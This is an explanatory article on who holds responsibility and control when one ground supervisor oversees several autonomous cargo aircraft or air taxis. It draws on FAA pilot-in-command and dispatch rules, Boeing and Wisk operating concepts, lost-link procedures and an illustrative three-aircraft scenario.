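# Supervising several autonomous aircraft at once: who is responsible and who is in control

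## Who answers for a flight today

In multi-vehicle supervision, one person on the ground oversees several highly automated aircraft at once. The aircraft fly themselves along approved plans, and the supervisor steps in only to command a change of plan. Companies that develop uncrewed cargo aircraft, delivery drones and air taxis want to work this way because pilots are costly and in short supply. But aviation law developed on the assumption that each aircraft has a pilot on board who flies it and answers for it. A supervisor may be legally responsible for every aircraft on the screen but able to send only a few kinds of command, and none to an aircraft whose radio link has failed. Regulators, companies and researchers disagree about who should answer for such flights.

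In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil flying under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), whose current text is online in the eCFR. Part 91 contains the general operating rules, Part 121 the rules for airlines and large charter carriers, and Part 135 the rules for smaller commercial carriers such as air taxi firms.

### The pilot in command

The basic rule, section 91.3 in the eCFR (*Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot in command directly responsible for how the aircraft is operated and gives that person the final say. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from any rule of Part 91, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must then send the FAA's Administrator a written report if the Administrator asks for one.

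Section 1.1 of the eCFR defines the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight, has been designated as pilot in command "before or during the flight", and holds the ratings the flight requires. Command can therefore pass from one pilot to another in the air, as it does on long flights with relief crews. A captain remains the pilot in command while the co-pilot or autopilot is flying.

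In an emergency, such as smoke in the cabin, a pilot may leave the assigned route without waiting for a controller's permission. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a chapter of its manual for pilots. Airline captains have a stricter reporting duty than section 91.3 imposes. Under the eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the part of the airline rules that governs the conduct of flights, a captain who declares an emergency and deviates from the rules must send a written report within ten days of returning to home base, even if nobody asks for one.

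US law already allows a pilot to hold command, and this emergency power, without being aboard. Under the eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, the remote pilot in command of a small drone may also break the small-drone rules (Part 107) as far as an emergency requires, and must provide the same report on request. It is less clear how much of the pilot in command's role remains when one person on the ground supervises many aircraft. Section 91.3 uses the singular ("an aircraft", "that aircraft"), but it does not limit how many aircraft one person may command at once.

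In a letter of legal interpretation, the FAA (2010) explained that the airline provisions on operational control apply in place of the general rule in section 91.3 to the extent that they set specific requirements. The captain still commands the aircraft and crew during flight time, is responsible for the safety of everyone and everything aboard, and has full authority over the other crew members. The FAA confirmed in the same letter that in flight the pilot in command keeps the ultimate authority to decide that an operation is necessary even if it cannot fully comply with the regulations. The airline rules also give a second group of people duties towards the flight.

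### Operational control and the dispatcher

Section 1.1 defines operational control as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a flight". Under section 121.533, which covers scheduled domestic flights, the airline, as certificate holder, is responsible for operational control, and the corresponding rules for international and charter flights begin the same way. A company can hold this responsibility because section 1.1 defines a "person" to include companies, associations and government bodies as well as individuals, though the definition does not list software.

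Aviation lawyers and engineers usually reserve the word "operator" for this company. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues from a committee of the standards body ASTM International, stresses that "operator" does not mean "pilot". It describes tiers of operational control, in which senior managers, such as the director of operations and the chief pilot, approve procedures and methods, and dispatchers and pilots apply them to individual flights. A company therefore exercises much of its control over a flight long before take-off, through training, written procedures and the choice of who may do what. By law, an airline must employ a full-time director of safety and a full-time director of operations, among other managers, under the eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*.

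The dispatcher is the member of this structure who most resembles a multi-vehicle supervisor. A dispatcher works on the ground, holds an FAA certificate and shares certain duties with the pilot in command. For domestic flights, section 121.533 divides the work as follows:

- The pilot in command and the dispatcher are jointly responsible for preflight planning, for delaying the flight and for its dispatch release, the document that authorises it to go.
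- The dispatcher alone is responsible for monitoring the flight's progress, for issuing information necessary to its safety, and for cancelling or redispatching it if either of the two believes that it cannot operate or continue safely as planned.
- The pilot in command alone commands the aircraft and crew during flight time.

For international flights, the dispatcher issues "instructions" as well as information, but this small difference in wording still leaves the pilot in command. The eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* requires both the pilot and the dispatcher to sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop it from leaving.

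Suppose a storm moves towards the destination while the aircraft is in flight. The dispatcher, who can see weather and airport reports for the whole region, tells the pilot. If either the pilot or the dispatcher thinks the plan is no longer safe, the dispatcher must redispatch the flight, perhaps to another airport, and both must agree to any amendment to the release. The pilot then flies the new route. The dispatcher has a large say in where the aircraft goes but cannot steer it. The arrangement is meant to ensure that two people with different information agree, which the FAA's guidance circular *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016) justifies as a way to reduce decision errors.

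The circular also addresses pressure from inside the company. After a fatal airline accident in January 2000, US accident investigators recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight to keep to the schedule. In response, the FAA advises airlines to keep business management separate from operational control, and warns that people without authority over operations must not impede those who have it. The advice matters for uncrewed fleets too, because a supervisor in a company's control room sits much closer to its commercial staff than a captain in the air does.

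Under normal circumstances, a dispatcher may already monitor several aircraft while planning and releasing others. An emergency on one flight sharply raises the workload, and the FAA warns that the resulting errors or omissions could endanger the others. Its remedy is for airlines to write procedures for isolating the emergency, handing the dispatcher's remaining flights to a qualified colleague and adding staff where needed. This is a useful but limited precedent for one person overseeing many autonomous aircraft, because the flights a busy dispatcher neglects still have a pilot in command aboard, while a supervisor's other aircraft would have only their automation.

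### Flight following and flight locating

Airline rules also cover supplemental operations, which are charter flights whose times and places the carrier negotiates with the customer. These flights have no dispatcher. Under section 121.537, the pilot in command shares responsibility with the company's director of operations for starting a flight, continuing it, diverting it and ending it. On paper, this joint duty extends further into the flight than the dispatcher's, which covers planning, delay and release. The director may delegate the functions but not the responsibility for them.

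Flight followers take on those functions. A flight follower ordinarily tracks a flight and passes information to its pilot, but the job is larger in US charter operations. The FAA's 2016 circular treats the flight follower as the director's designee, who routinely plans flights, prepares the flight release, follows the flight's progress and may join the pilot in delaying it. According to the FAA's *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), a flight follower currently needs no dispatcher certificate but does need the director's authorisation to exercise operational control. These powers do not include command of the aircraft.

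The law requires little monitoring by flight followers. Under the eCFR's *Flight following system; requirements*, a charter carrier that uses such a system must have enough staff and facilities to give crews the information they need, and some means of communication, "such as telephone, telegraph, or radio", to learn of departures, arrivals, diversions and mechanical delays. Another provision, which the FAA intends to keep, expressly states that the system need not include in-flight monitoring by a flight following centre. The carrier may hire outsiders to provide the facilities, but it remains primarily responsible for operational control. Likening a multi-vehicle supervisor to a flight follower therefore means comparing the job to one with light duties, which depends on a pilot aboard to deal with whatever happens between take-off and landing.

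The FAA's 2026 proposed rule covers where dispatchers and flight followers may work. In March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency began letting a small number of carriers do this work outside their approved centres, in some cases from employees' homes. Members of Congress objected on safety grounds, and a 2024 statute prohibited remote dispatching. The proposal, published on 22 May 2026, would write the ban into the airline rules for both jobs, with one exception. If an emergency or other event makes a centre inoperable, the carrier may work from another location for up to 14 consecutive days without further approval, but must notify the FAA within 24 hours of each use. As of 13 August 2026, the eCFR still had the old text on flight following.

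The FAA proposes the ban mainly as a precaution. It acknowledges that no accidents have been associated with remote dispatching and that no carrier currently practises it. It wants dispatchers to have secure internet access, proper communication equipment and freedom from distraction, and to work in a centre that inspectors have examined. The proposal does not apply to supervisors of uncrewed aircraft as such. It would still be odd to set a lower standard for their workplaces than for those of dispatchers, since dispatchers advise a pilot and uncrewed aircraft have no pilot aboard.

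Under Part 135 the carrier is again responsible for operational control, and it must list by name and title the people authorised to exercise it. Under the eCFR's *Flight locating requirements*, if a flight has no FAA flight plan, the carrier must hold the basic details that one would contain. It must also have procedures for promptly alerting the FAA or a search and rescue facility if the aircraft is overdue or missing. If the flight will pass through an area without communications, the carrier must know where and when contact should resume. These requirements help the carrier know when and where to start a search, but they do not require anyone to watch the flight or advise its pilot.

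### Authority, responsibility and accountability

These rules use "responsible" in several senses. A captain is responsible for passengers' safety, a dispatcher for sending a weather report, and a company for overall operational control. The ASTM committee behind the white paper, AC377, distinguishes three ideas that the word tends to combine. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility, which is closely tied to authority, is the duty to complete an assigned task successfully. Accountability is "the obligation to answer for an action taken by a responsible entity". The committee excluded legal liability, meaning who pays damages, from its definitions.

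On a conventional flight, the captain has authority, responsibility and accountability, because the captain decides, carries out the task or sees that others do, and reports afterwards. At a charter carrier, these three roles can be divided between people. The director of operations may give a flight follower the authority to release a flight and the task of following it, but must still answer for the result. Section 121.537 calls this a responsibility that cannot be delegated, though it is closer to what the committee calls accountability.

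Automation can take part in this division up to a limit. Blanks and colleagues point out that systems such as autopilot and automatic trim already have authority over narrow tasks, and that the pilot can take this authority back during the flight. They expect people to delegate much wider authority and responsibility to future systems, but argue that only a human being or a human organisation can be accountable. They compare this to an airline sending an engine to an outside workshop for overhaul. The workshop does the work and makes many decisions along the way, but the airline remains accountable for proper maintenance.

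The analogy works well for the duty to answer, but less well for how an airline can fulfil that duty. An airline can audit a workshop and inspect an engine before the next flight, whereas a decision made by automation in the air takes effect at once. The white paper partly acknowledges this by making the company's accountability depend on transparency. The company needs to understand how the automation makes decisions and be able to configure it to follow approved procedures.

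Blanks and colleagues also distinguish control authority from command authority. Control authority is the power to make the aircraft move, and command authority is the power to decide what the flight does, including whether to break a rule in an emergency. They suggest that automation can take over all the work of the pilot at the controls without necessarily taking over command. They add that current regulations give the power to deviate from the rules in flight only to the pilot in command, never to the company as a whole. That is accurate for section 91.3, but in airline operations a dispatcher who cannot reach the pilot also has an emergency power.

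### One person and many aircraft

The new arrangements are described by the ratio of pilots to aircraft. In a 1:1 operation one remote pilot handles one aircraft, in a 1:many operation one person oversees several, and in an m:N operation a team of m people oversees N aircraft. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA-led paper from 2022 by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, illustrates the 1:many case with one pilot near Fort Worth, Texas, and four cargo aircraft. One aircraft has just taken off, another is heading towards the busy Dallas-Fort Worth area, a third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining the traffic pattern at a small airport without a control tower. The pilot may have to talk to three sets of controllers, listen to a shared radio frequency for the fourth aircraft, and monitor four data connections. In the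 m:N version of the same example, four pilots divide the aircraft among themselves. Two take one demanding flight each, and the other two work as a pair on the remaining aircraft, one in command and one in support.

Each of those data connections is a command link, which carries instructions from the ground station to the aircraft and information back. When the link fails, the aircraft is in a lost-link state. The pilot can no longer send it instructions, so it must be able to continue safely by itself. A captain in a cockpit doesn't have this problem, because a radio failure cuts off advice from the ground but leaves the controls working.

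Engineers describe the human part in such systems by its position relative to the control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the system waits for that person to act or to approve. With a person *on* the loop, it acts without waiting, while the person watches and can intervene. Blanks and colleagues speak of a human *over* the loop, who gives guidance and oversight that influence the system's behaviour while the automation has authority to act without further permission. The border between "on" and "over" is loose, and authors place it differently. Sakakeeny and colleagues avoid the problem by defining five levels of automation:

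1. Under human control, a person performs the function without help.
2. Under shared control, the machine assists, or acts with human approval.
3. Under supervisory control, the machine acts without approval and informs the human, who may intervene at will.
4. Under automated control, the human becomes involved only when the machine calls for it.
5. Under fully automated control, the system never needs the human.

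The person chooses when to step in at the third level but not at the fourth, and this difference matters for accountability.

A single flight can pass through several of these levels within minutes. The NASA paper gives the example of keeping aircraft apart. With one pilot per aircraft, air traffic control can take the lead while a potential conflict is still distant. As time runs short, the lead passes to the remote pilot, who has detect-and-avoid equipment to find other traffic, and in the last moments to the aircraft itself. When each pilot has many aircraft, delays in the pilot's response shift the lead towards automation. The pilot then leads at long range, the ground station's software at medium range and the aircraft at short range. After the link fails, the aircraft leads throughout. The example is theoretical and not based on a trial. The paper defines the leading role as authority,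 "not always responsibility", and leaves open whether a remote pilot should remain responsible for what the aircraft does once the aircraft has authority.

The table compares the multi-vehicle supervisor with the three established roles. "Disputed" marks points without agreement. The job titles are also unsettled, since the FAA's proposed Part 108 for drone flights beyond visual line of sight would split the work between an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator.

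| | Pilot in command | Dispatcher | Flight follower (charter operations) | Multi-vehicle supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of flights** | Normally one | Often several | No number fixed in section 121.537 | Several; the safe maximum is disputed |
| **Means of influence** | The controls, and orders to the crew | Information to the pilot; joint release; cancelling or redispatching | Information to the pilot; release or delay on the director's behalf | Changes of plan over the command link; none after lost link |
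| **Legal duty** | Direct responsibility for the aircraft's operation and the safety of the flight | Joint duty for planning, delay and release; sole duty to monitor | Tasks delegated by the director of operations, who keeps the responsibility | Disputed |
| **Licence** | Pilot certificate, with the ratings that the flight requires | Aircraft dispatcher certificate | No dispatcher certificate; the director's authorisation | Disputed |
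| **Power in an emergency** | May depart from the rules as far as the emergency requires | May act alone only if the pilot is out of reach | May act alone only if the pilot is out of reach | Disputed |

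## What a supervisor can and cannot do during a flight

The most detailed published description of the supervisor's job is *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), from Boeing and its subsidiary Wisk Aero, a Californian company developing a pilotless air taxi. It follows a flight from planning to landing and names the person or system that acts at each step. The electric aircraft it describes take off and land vertically and carry four to six passengers, typically over 30 to 60 nautical miles. They cruise at 110 to 120 knots (about 200 to 220 km/h), between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground.

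A concept of operations is a planning document in which companies explain to regulators and partners how people would use a new system. It has no legal force. This one covers 2028 to 2032, when each supervisor would oversee up to three aircraft. The actual number would depend on human-factors studies and regulators' approval. Boeing also accepts that supervising several aircraft at once must first prove at least as safe as piloted flight.

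Wisk (2026) has since reported a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor handled three aircraft, but the company cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified both the aircraft and the airline that flies it. According to Daleo in *Breaking New Ground*, that process includes specific requirements for the ground station and the supervisors.

### One flight from planning to landing

Preparation starts with the fleet manager, who works in the company's control room. Boeing gives this person the formal role of dispatcher. The fleet manager prepares the mission intent, the plan for one flight, which contains the route in space and time, the predicted energy use and reserves, the procedures for likely problems, and the alternate landing sites. The alternates include other vertiports, the small airports that air taxis use, and emergency landing zones, which may be just a surveyed piece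 of open ground, such as a golf course. The fleet manager also files a flight plan with air traffic control and reserves a landing pad, while a communications company reserves radio spectrum for the command link.

Shortly before departure, the supervisor reviews the main details of the mission intent and accepts or rejects it. A supervisor who accepts it becomes responsible for "the operation and safety of the aircraft" and has final authority over changes to the plan. This wording closely follows the legal definition of a pilot in command, and Boeing's step-by-step account calls the supervisor's responsibility "legal responsibility". A company's planning document cannot assign legal responsibility by itself, so the phrase is best read as a proposal for what the law should recognise.

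In Boeing's sequence, the supervisor accepts responsibility before the ground crew has finished boarding the passengers and checking the aircraft. The supervisor is not at the vertiport and cannot walk around the aircraft, so trained ground staff determine whether it is airworthy and verify its weight and balance. The supervisor oversees this work remotely and is responsible for what the staff find.

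The ground crew then tows the aircraft to the pad, because it cannot taxi under its own power. The supervisor asks air traffic control for clearance to take off and fly the whole plan, and sends the aircraft a signal that authorises take-off. The aircraft takes off autonomously at some point within its time slot.

Two layers of onboard software fly the aircraft. The mission management system holds the plan and turns it into commands, and the vehicle management system carries them out. The supervisor monitors the aircraft's progress and energy reserves, as well as the weather, and speaks to air traffic control when necessary. Boeing expects these conversations to be rare, because fixed routes and written agreements with controllers would settle most matters in advance, and synthetic or recorded voices could make some routine radio calls. In *Written Testimony of Tyler Painter* (2025), Wisk's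 chief financial officer told a congressional subcommittee that the aircraft would at first fly only predetermined routes to predetermined destinations.

The radio stays quiet only if those arrangements hold. When a supervisor has three aircraft in different sectors, two controllers may call at once. Boeing considers this normal but exceptional, and suggests aids such as a single button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out. It says human-factors studies and operational tests must prove these aids safe.

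Before landing, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and the controllers confirm that the pad and time slot are still available. The supervisor makes a final system check and orders the landing. The aircraft then lands itself and switches off its motors. Once the final report is in, the supervisor drops the command link, which ends the supervisor's responsibility. Accidentally losing the link in flight does not end it, because Boeing wants supervisors to remain responsible through all phases of flight.

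### The supervisor's commands

Boeing's concept and Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, an article from November 2023, between them give the supervisor a short list of powers:

- accept or reject the mission intent, and approve later changes to it
- authorise take-off and landing
- choose another path from the options in the route database
- set a heading or altitude in response to a controller's instruction
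- put the aircraft in a holding pattern, take a later landing slot or divert to another site
- order an immediate precautionary landing
- override an emergency procedure that the aircraft has already started, provided the link works

In every case, the aircraft works out and flies the manoeuvre itself. The supervisor has no "stick and rudder pedals", as Wisk puts it. Wisk's current design, Generation 6, has no throttle either, according to the magazine of CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers.

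Heading and altitude commands come closest to flying the aircraft. They resemble the settings an airline pilot dials into an autopilot, and they exist because an air traffic controller may need to turn an aircraft off its route at short notice. They take more of the supervisor's attention than a change of destination, so Boeing suggests giving a supervisor fewer aircraft while these commands are in use. The aircraft must still have a complete path to fly during a detour, so that it does not stay on a temporary heading indefinitely if the link fails.

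The supervisor's "final authority" covers a limited set of options. In an emergency, a captain can choose to land in a field that appears in no database. A supervisor can order a landing as soon as possible, but relies on onboard software to help find the site and fly the approach. According to Wisk's *Your Questions, Answered*, the aircraft also validates every command or flight plan it receives before carrying it out. Wisk presents this as a defence against hackers, but it could also catch a supervisor's mistakes. However, if the software treats the flight rules as fixed limits, a supervisor may have the legal power under section 91.3 to break them in an emergency but no way to use that power.

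Wisk has changed how it describes its supervisors more than it has changed their controls. Aerospace America reported that the company did not call them pilots. Gary Gysin, then its chief executive, described the role as "more akin to ATC than a traditional pilot" in an interview in Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility Targeting autonomous flight operations from the beginning*. Boeing's concept also says that the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot". Wisk's current question-and-answer page now says that the supervisor "acts as pilot-in-command of their assigned aircraft". Painter's testimony used a vaguer term, "remote crewmembers".

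These descriptions don't strictly contradict one another, because command is a legal position and a captain keeps it while the autopilot flies. But an air traffic controller instructs the people who fly aircraft and does not command the aircraft. If the supervisor's job resembles a controller's, it is harder to justify giving the supervisor a captain's responsibility. In 2023 Wisk also left open whether supervisors should be qualified as commercial pilots, air traffic controllers or both. The company said it would suggest requirements to the FAA, which would make the final decision.

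It is also unclear whether the supervisor alone can redirect a flight. Passengers can press a button to reach a hospitality manager on the ground, for example when someone falls ill. On Wisk's current page, it appears that the hospitality manager would then direct the aircraft to continue or to go to another vertiport. Boeing makes hospitality staff responsible for passengers' health and leaves decisions about the flight to the supervisor, but it also lets passengers use the button to "trigger contingency or emergency scenarios". The two accounts are consistent only if each such request goes through the supervisor, and neither company says so explicitly.

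### What happens without the supervisor's approval

Boeing sorts the aircraft's functions by how much human involvement they allow. Navigation along the planned route is a predictable sequence that a person starts, supervises and may interrupt. In emergencies, the automation chooses from pre-defined responses, and a person may intervene. For stability, the human is "over the loop", which Boeing defines as being unable to intervene. This definition is much stricter than the one in the ASTM committee's white paper, where a human over the loop still guides the system.

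**Stability and flight control.** The aircraft balances itself at all times, and nobody on the ground can take over the controls. Wisk's *How Autonomous Flight Works* describes three flight computers that run in parallel and compare results by vote, so the system can isolate a faulty one. The automation also handles situations that would keep an airline crew very busy, such as an engine failure or a jammed control surface.

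**Collision avoidance.** Wisk's *Self-Flying Aircraft* lists four layers of protection against other traffic. Planners design routes that avoid it, then check each flight plan for conflicts. In flight, air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. If this separation breaks down, the onboard detect-and-avoid equipment can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre at once to prevent a near collision. Under Boeing's concept, the aircraft follows the advisory automatically. Afterwards, the supervisor may command the return to course, or the aircraft may return by itself.

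Boeing's document is inconsistent about whether the supervisor could stop such a manoeuvre. One passage says that intervention in hazard avoidance "will be possible but will not be required". Another puts the supervisor "over the loop" for detect-and-avoid manoeuvres, and the document defines "over the loop" to mean that the supervisor cannot intervene. Wisk's *Autonomy, explained* does not settle the matter, because it says only that the aircraft notifies the supervisor when it takes steps to avoid a hazard.

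**Lost link.** When the command link fails, the aircraft and the people on the ground follow a sequence that they know in advance:

1. The aircraft tries to restore the link.
2. Meanwhile it continues along its planned route, according to the last clearance from air traffic control.
3. If the link does not return, the aircraft's transponder sends code 7400, which tells controllers that the aircraft has lost its link.
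4. The supervisor contacts the controllers by other means and verifies that the aircraft is sending the code.
5. The controllers start their own lost-link procedures, and vertiport managers coordinate the landing sites along the route.

If something else also fails, the onboard software switches from these procedures to emergency ones. Boeing expects lost links to be very rare and does not consider them life-threatening. Wisk similarly says that the connection is "not safety-critical", because the aircraft would continue to its destination or, if needed, to an alternative site. Its page on how autonomous flight works describes onboard logic "executing safe landing procedures if communication drops", which could mean the same thing or landing early. Controllers need to know which, because they have to clear the airspace ahead of an aircraft that no one can redirect.

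The older Wisk page also claims that the supervisor can intervene "at any point during the flight by sending a new command". That is impossible while the link is lost. Boeing correctly says that supervisors can override the aircraft's flight plan "unless an aircraft has lost its C2 link", where C2 means command and control.

**Other failures.** The onboard software also starts the response when the aircraft loses satellite navigation, has trouble with its motors or batteries, or runs short of energy. For example, if the aircraft no longer has enough energy to reach its destination, it diverts to a planned alternate. The supervisor receives a notification and can override the procedure while the link works. In a cockpit, the captain usually decides before the crew or autopilot acts, whereas here the aircraft acts first and a supervisor who does not object has in effect agreed.

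### Why designers limit the supervisor's part

An aircraft can travel a long way while a supervisor responds to an alert. At 120 knots, it flies half a nautical mile, or about 930 metres, in the 15 seconds a supervisor might need to notice the alert, work out which aircraft it concerns, understand the problem and send a command. If another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same speed, the gap between them closes by about 1,850 metres in that time. The 15 seconds is an illustrative figure, not a measured one, but even in five seconds the aircraft flies about 310 metres. Five seconds is also far too long to wait for a correction when an aircraft must balance itself continuously.

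Wisk's main argument is about supervisors' state of mind as well as their reaction time. Jonathan Lovegren, the company's chief of autonomy and airspace integration, told Aviation Week that when all goes well, supervisors will "not be doing much at all". People who have been relaxed for a long time, he argued, are poor at suddenly doing very demanding work. Wisk does not want to turn each supervisor in a quiet control room into "a fighter pilot during an emergency". The aircraft therefore starts an automatic landing when its propulsion or flight systems develop a critical problem, without waiting for anyone to respond.

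This is a strong argument against a manual takeover. Remote hand-flying would demand the most skill when the supervisor knew least about the situation, over a link that might add delay or fail. The argument also fits Boeing's remark that "people are poor at simple monitoring functions". But it also applies, beyond what Wisk intends, to the supervisor's remaining power to order an immediate precautionary landing, an emergency decision that must be made after a long period of doing very little. Removing the stick prevents a surprised supervisor from mishandling it, but the supervisor still has to recognise the danger and choose the right command.

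Lovegren also points out that pilot error contributes to most of the accident sequences that US investigators study. This alone doesn't show that automation would do better, because accident records seldom include flights in which pilots prevented an accident. Wisk's claim that automation already performs about 93% of pilot functions on a commercial airliner has a similar weakness, because a count of functions gives the same weight to holding an altitude as to deciding where to land with a sick passenger.

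Limiting the supervisor's role also has an economic reason. The less attention each aircraft needs, the more aircraft one person can watch, and Wisk hopes to move from three per supervisor to five, eight or even ten. Wisk's *Efficiency Through Automation* describes using preflight planning to reduce intervention during the flight. Safety and cost both favor this design, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed to it. A manufacturer that wanted only safety might also remove the stick, but it would have less reason to give each supervisor more aircraft.

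The unreliable link is a separate reason to design aircraft that can stay safe without human commands, since otherwise every lost link would become an emergency. For the same reason, the supervisor can never be the only protection against any danger that might occur while the link is down.

### Three air taxis under one supervisor

Suppose one supervisor has accepted three flights, and three events occur within half a minute. The times below are illustrative assumptions, not figures from Boeing, Wisk or any trial.

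Aircraft A is cruising at 120 knots when its equipment detects a light aircraft on a converging course, 25 seconds from the closest approach. A begins to climb at once, and an alert appears on the supervisor's screen. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand the situation, A will have flown about 930 metres by then, leaving ten seconds for a command to reach the aircraft, pass its validation and alter the climb. Even a correct command would add little at that point, and a wrong one could steer A back towards the other aircraft.

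Ten seconds after A's alert, aircraft B, which is due to land in eight minutes, loses its command link. B continues along its route and starts to send code 7400. The supervisor telephones air traffic control and confirms on the traffic display, which gets its data through a separate channel, that controllers can see the code. If B's destination then closes, the supervisor will know but cannot send that information to the aircraft. Whether B can detect the closure itself depends on where its landing-hazard sensors are. Boeing allows for sensors on the aircraft, on the ground or both. A ground sensor will not help if it can warn B only through the failed link. The supervisor can still ask the vertiport manager to clear the pad and the controllers to keep other traffic away.

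Thirty seconds after A's alert, the vertiport manager reports that a broken-down aircraft is blocking the pad reserved for aircraft C. C is four minutes from landing and has enough energy to hold for another five minutes before it must leave for an alternate. Boeing gives this decision to the supervisor, who can put C in a holding pattern, arrange a later slot or divert it. The supervisor needs a new clearance from air traffic control, and the fleet manager can help find a free pad. If the supervisor does nothing, C's energy monitoring will eventually make it divert, but by then it may have fewer sites within reach.

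| Aircraft and event | Who decides | Time available (illustrative) | Can an override arrive? | Who is responsible under the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** avoids traffic | Onboard automation | 25 seconds | Not in time to help; Boeing's text is also unclear on whether one is possible | The supervisor for the flight; air traffic control for separating traffic |
| **B** loses its link | Onboard automation, following the accepted plan and the last clearance | 8 minutes to landing | No, unless the link returns | The supervisor for the flight; air traffic control for separating traffic |
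| **C** has a blocked landing pad | The supervisor, with clearance from air traffic control | 4 minutes, plus 5 minutes of holding | Yes | The supervisor for the flight; air traffic control for separating traffic |

A and B produce the most alarming messages, but the supervisor can do almost nothing to change what either aircraft does. C's problem is less dramatic and comes last, but it is the only one that needs the supervisor's decision. A supervisor who watches A until it is safe and then talks on the telephone about B for three minutes has used most of the time before C was due to land. Boeing would allow the supervisor to hand the other aircraft to a colleague in such a case, but that transfer also takes time.

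The order of events also changes the result. If C's pad had closed a minute earlier, the supervisor could have diverted it before the other two alerts appeared, and would then have had a good chance of managing all three flights well. A supervisor's influence over one aircraft therefore depends partly on what happens to the others, which is not true of a captain with a single aircraft.

### Continuous responsibility, changing influence

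The scenario shows a mismatch between responsibility and influence that Boeing's concept creates but does not name. The supervisor is responsible for each aircraft from accepting the mission intent until dropping the link after landing, but their influence over it varies from event to event and can fall to zero.

"Influence" here means the ability to change what the aircraft does. Even without influence over B, the supervisor can help it by warning the controllers, and may know exactly where it is and what is wrong at its destination.

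Influence can fail for three separate reasons.

**The supervisor has no controls for some actions.** Nobody on the ground can correct a wobble, work the motors or fly a landing by hand, even with a good link and plenty of time. The manufacturer decides this when it designs the aircraft and the ground station, and the supervisor cannot change it during the flight. The supervisor also cannot use a route that is not in the database or a command that the aircraft's validation software rejects.

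When the link is down, the supervisor's command exists but cannot reach the aircraft. This affects one aircraft for a limited time, unless a wider failure cuts off several at once. Wisk uses both radio and satellite links to try to make this rarer. The company can also reduce the consequences by preparing good procedures for the aircraft to follow alone, but the supervisor still has no influence until the link returns.

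**No time or attention.** The command exists and the link works, but the supervisor cannot use them soon enough. An intervention succeeds only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time for the aircraft to respond < time available.*

For aircraft A, the supervisor's part alone takes 15 of the 25 seconds. For C there is plenty of time, but the supervisor may spend it on the other aircraft before noticing C's problem or turning to it. Adding a fourth aircraft could lengthen that delay even if C, its link and its controls stayed the same. Experiments are needed to find out how many aircraft a person can watch before the delay uses up the available time.

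A captain faces this third limit too, because a sudden failure near the ground may leave no time for any pilot to act. Captains also depend on equipment they cannot repair in flight. But a captain normally has controls that work without a radio link, and only one aircraft to attend to. Supervising several aircraft makes the third limit worse and adds two that captains seldom face in this form.

It matters which cause applied because each calls for a different remedy and leaves different evidence. Design documents can show whether a command existed, link records can show whether it could have arrived, and a log of alerts and actions can show how long the supervisor had to act and what else was happening. Aircraft A is harder to classify because of the inconsistency in Boeing's document. The cause was a missing control if the supervisor had no way to override the avoidance manoeuvre, and a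 lack of time if an override existed. The aircraft would have flown the same path either way, but if there was an override, an investigator could ask the supervisor why they did not use it.

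## The view that the supervisor should be pilot in command of every aircraft

The most conservative proposal keeps the role of pilot in command and gives it to the supervisor on every flight they oversee. Each aircraft would still have one person who is directly responsible for it and has the final say, but that person would be on the ground and might command three aircraft or thirty. Wisk currently describes its supervisors this way, and Boeing's concept is close to it.

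### The case for a named commander

Many people shape an autonomous flight before it leaves. Engineers write the software, managers approve the procedures, a fleet manager plans the route and a ground crew checks the aircraft. If the flight ends badly and they all share responsibility, each can blame someone else. A rule that puts one licensed person in command settles the question of responsibility before take-off. Everyone knows whose job it is to reject a bad plan, and investigators know whom to question first. The regulator can also suspend that person's licence, which gives them a reason, independent of their employer, to take care.

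Making the supervisor pilot in command also protects the supervisor from commercial pressure. Suppose storms are building along a route and a commercial manager wants three air taxis to leave on time. The manager can overrule a supervisor whose only duty is to follow company procedure, but a pilot in command can refuse to go. The FAA already advises airlines to keep business managers out of such decisions, but a legal power to refuse is stronger protection than advice.

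Air traffic controllers also need to be able to reach a person who can accept an instruction to turn, or decline it because the aircraft lacks the energy for a detour. Software can acknowledge a routine clearance, but when no procedure covers the situation, the controller needs someone with the authority to agree on what to do.

The last argument is that automation chooses among responses its designers prepared, and sooner or later a flight will meet an emergency they did not plan for. For example, smoke from a large fire might cover the planned landing sites and leave a closed military airfield as the only safe place within reach. US law lets only the pilot in command break a flight rule in such an emergency, apart from a limited power for airline dispatchers. On a flight without a pilot in command, nobody could lawfully decide to land there.

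### Small drones in US law

The US rules for small drones already put a person on the ground in command. Section 107.19 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the drone's operation, with final authority over it. FAA guidance, reproduced on Rupprecht Law's page *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, compares the role to that of a pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. Section 107.19 also requires the remote pilot to be able to direct the drone so that the flight complies with the rules, and to ensure that it poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. The pilot must therefore have some actual control over the aircraft, but remains responsible if that control fails.

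Under section 107.35, a person ordinarily may not "manipulate flight controls or act as a remote pilot in command" for more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time. The same limit applies to visual observers, who help the pilot by watching the drone with their own eyes. The FAA last amended the section in January 2021, in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (Federal Register).

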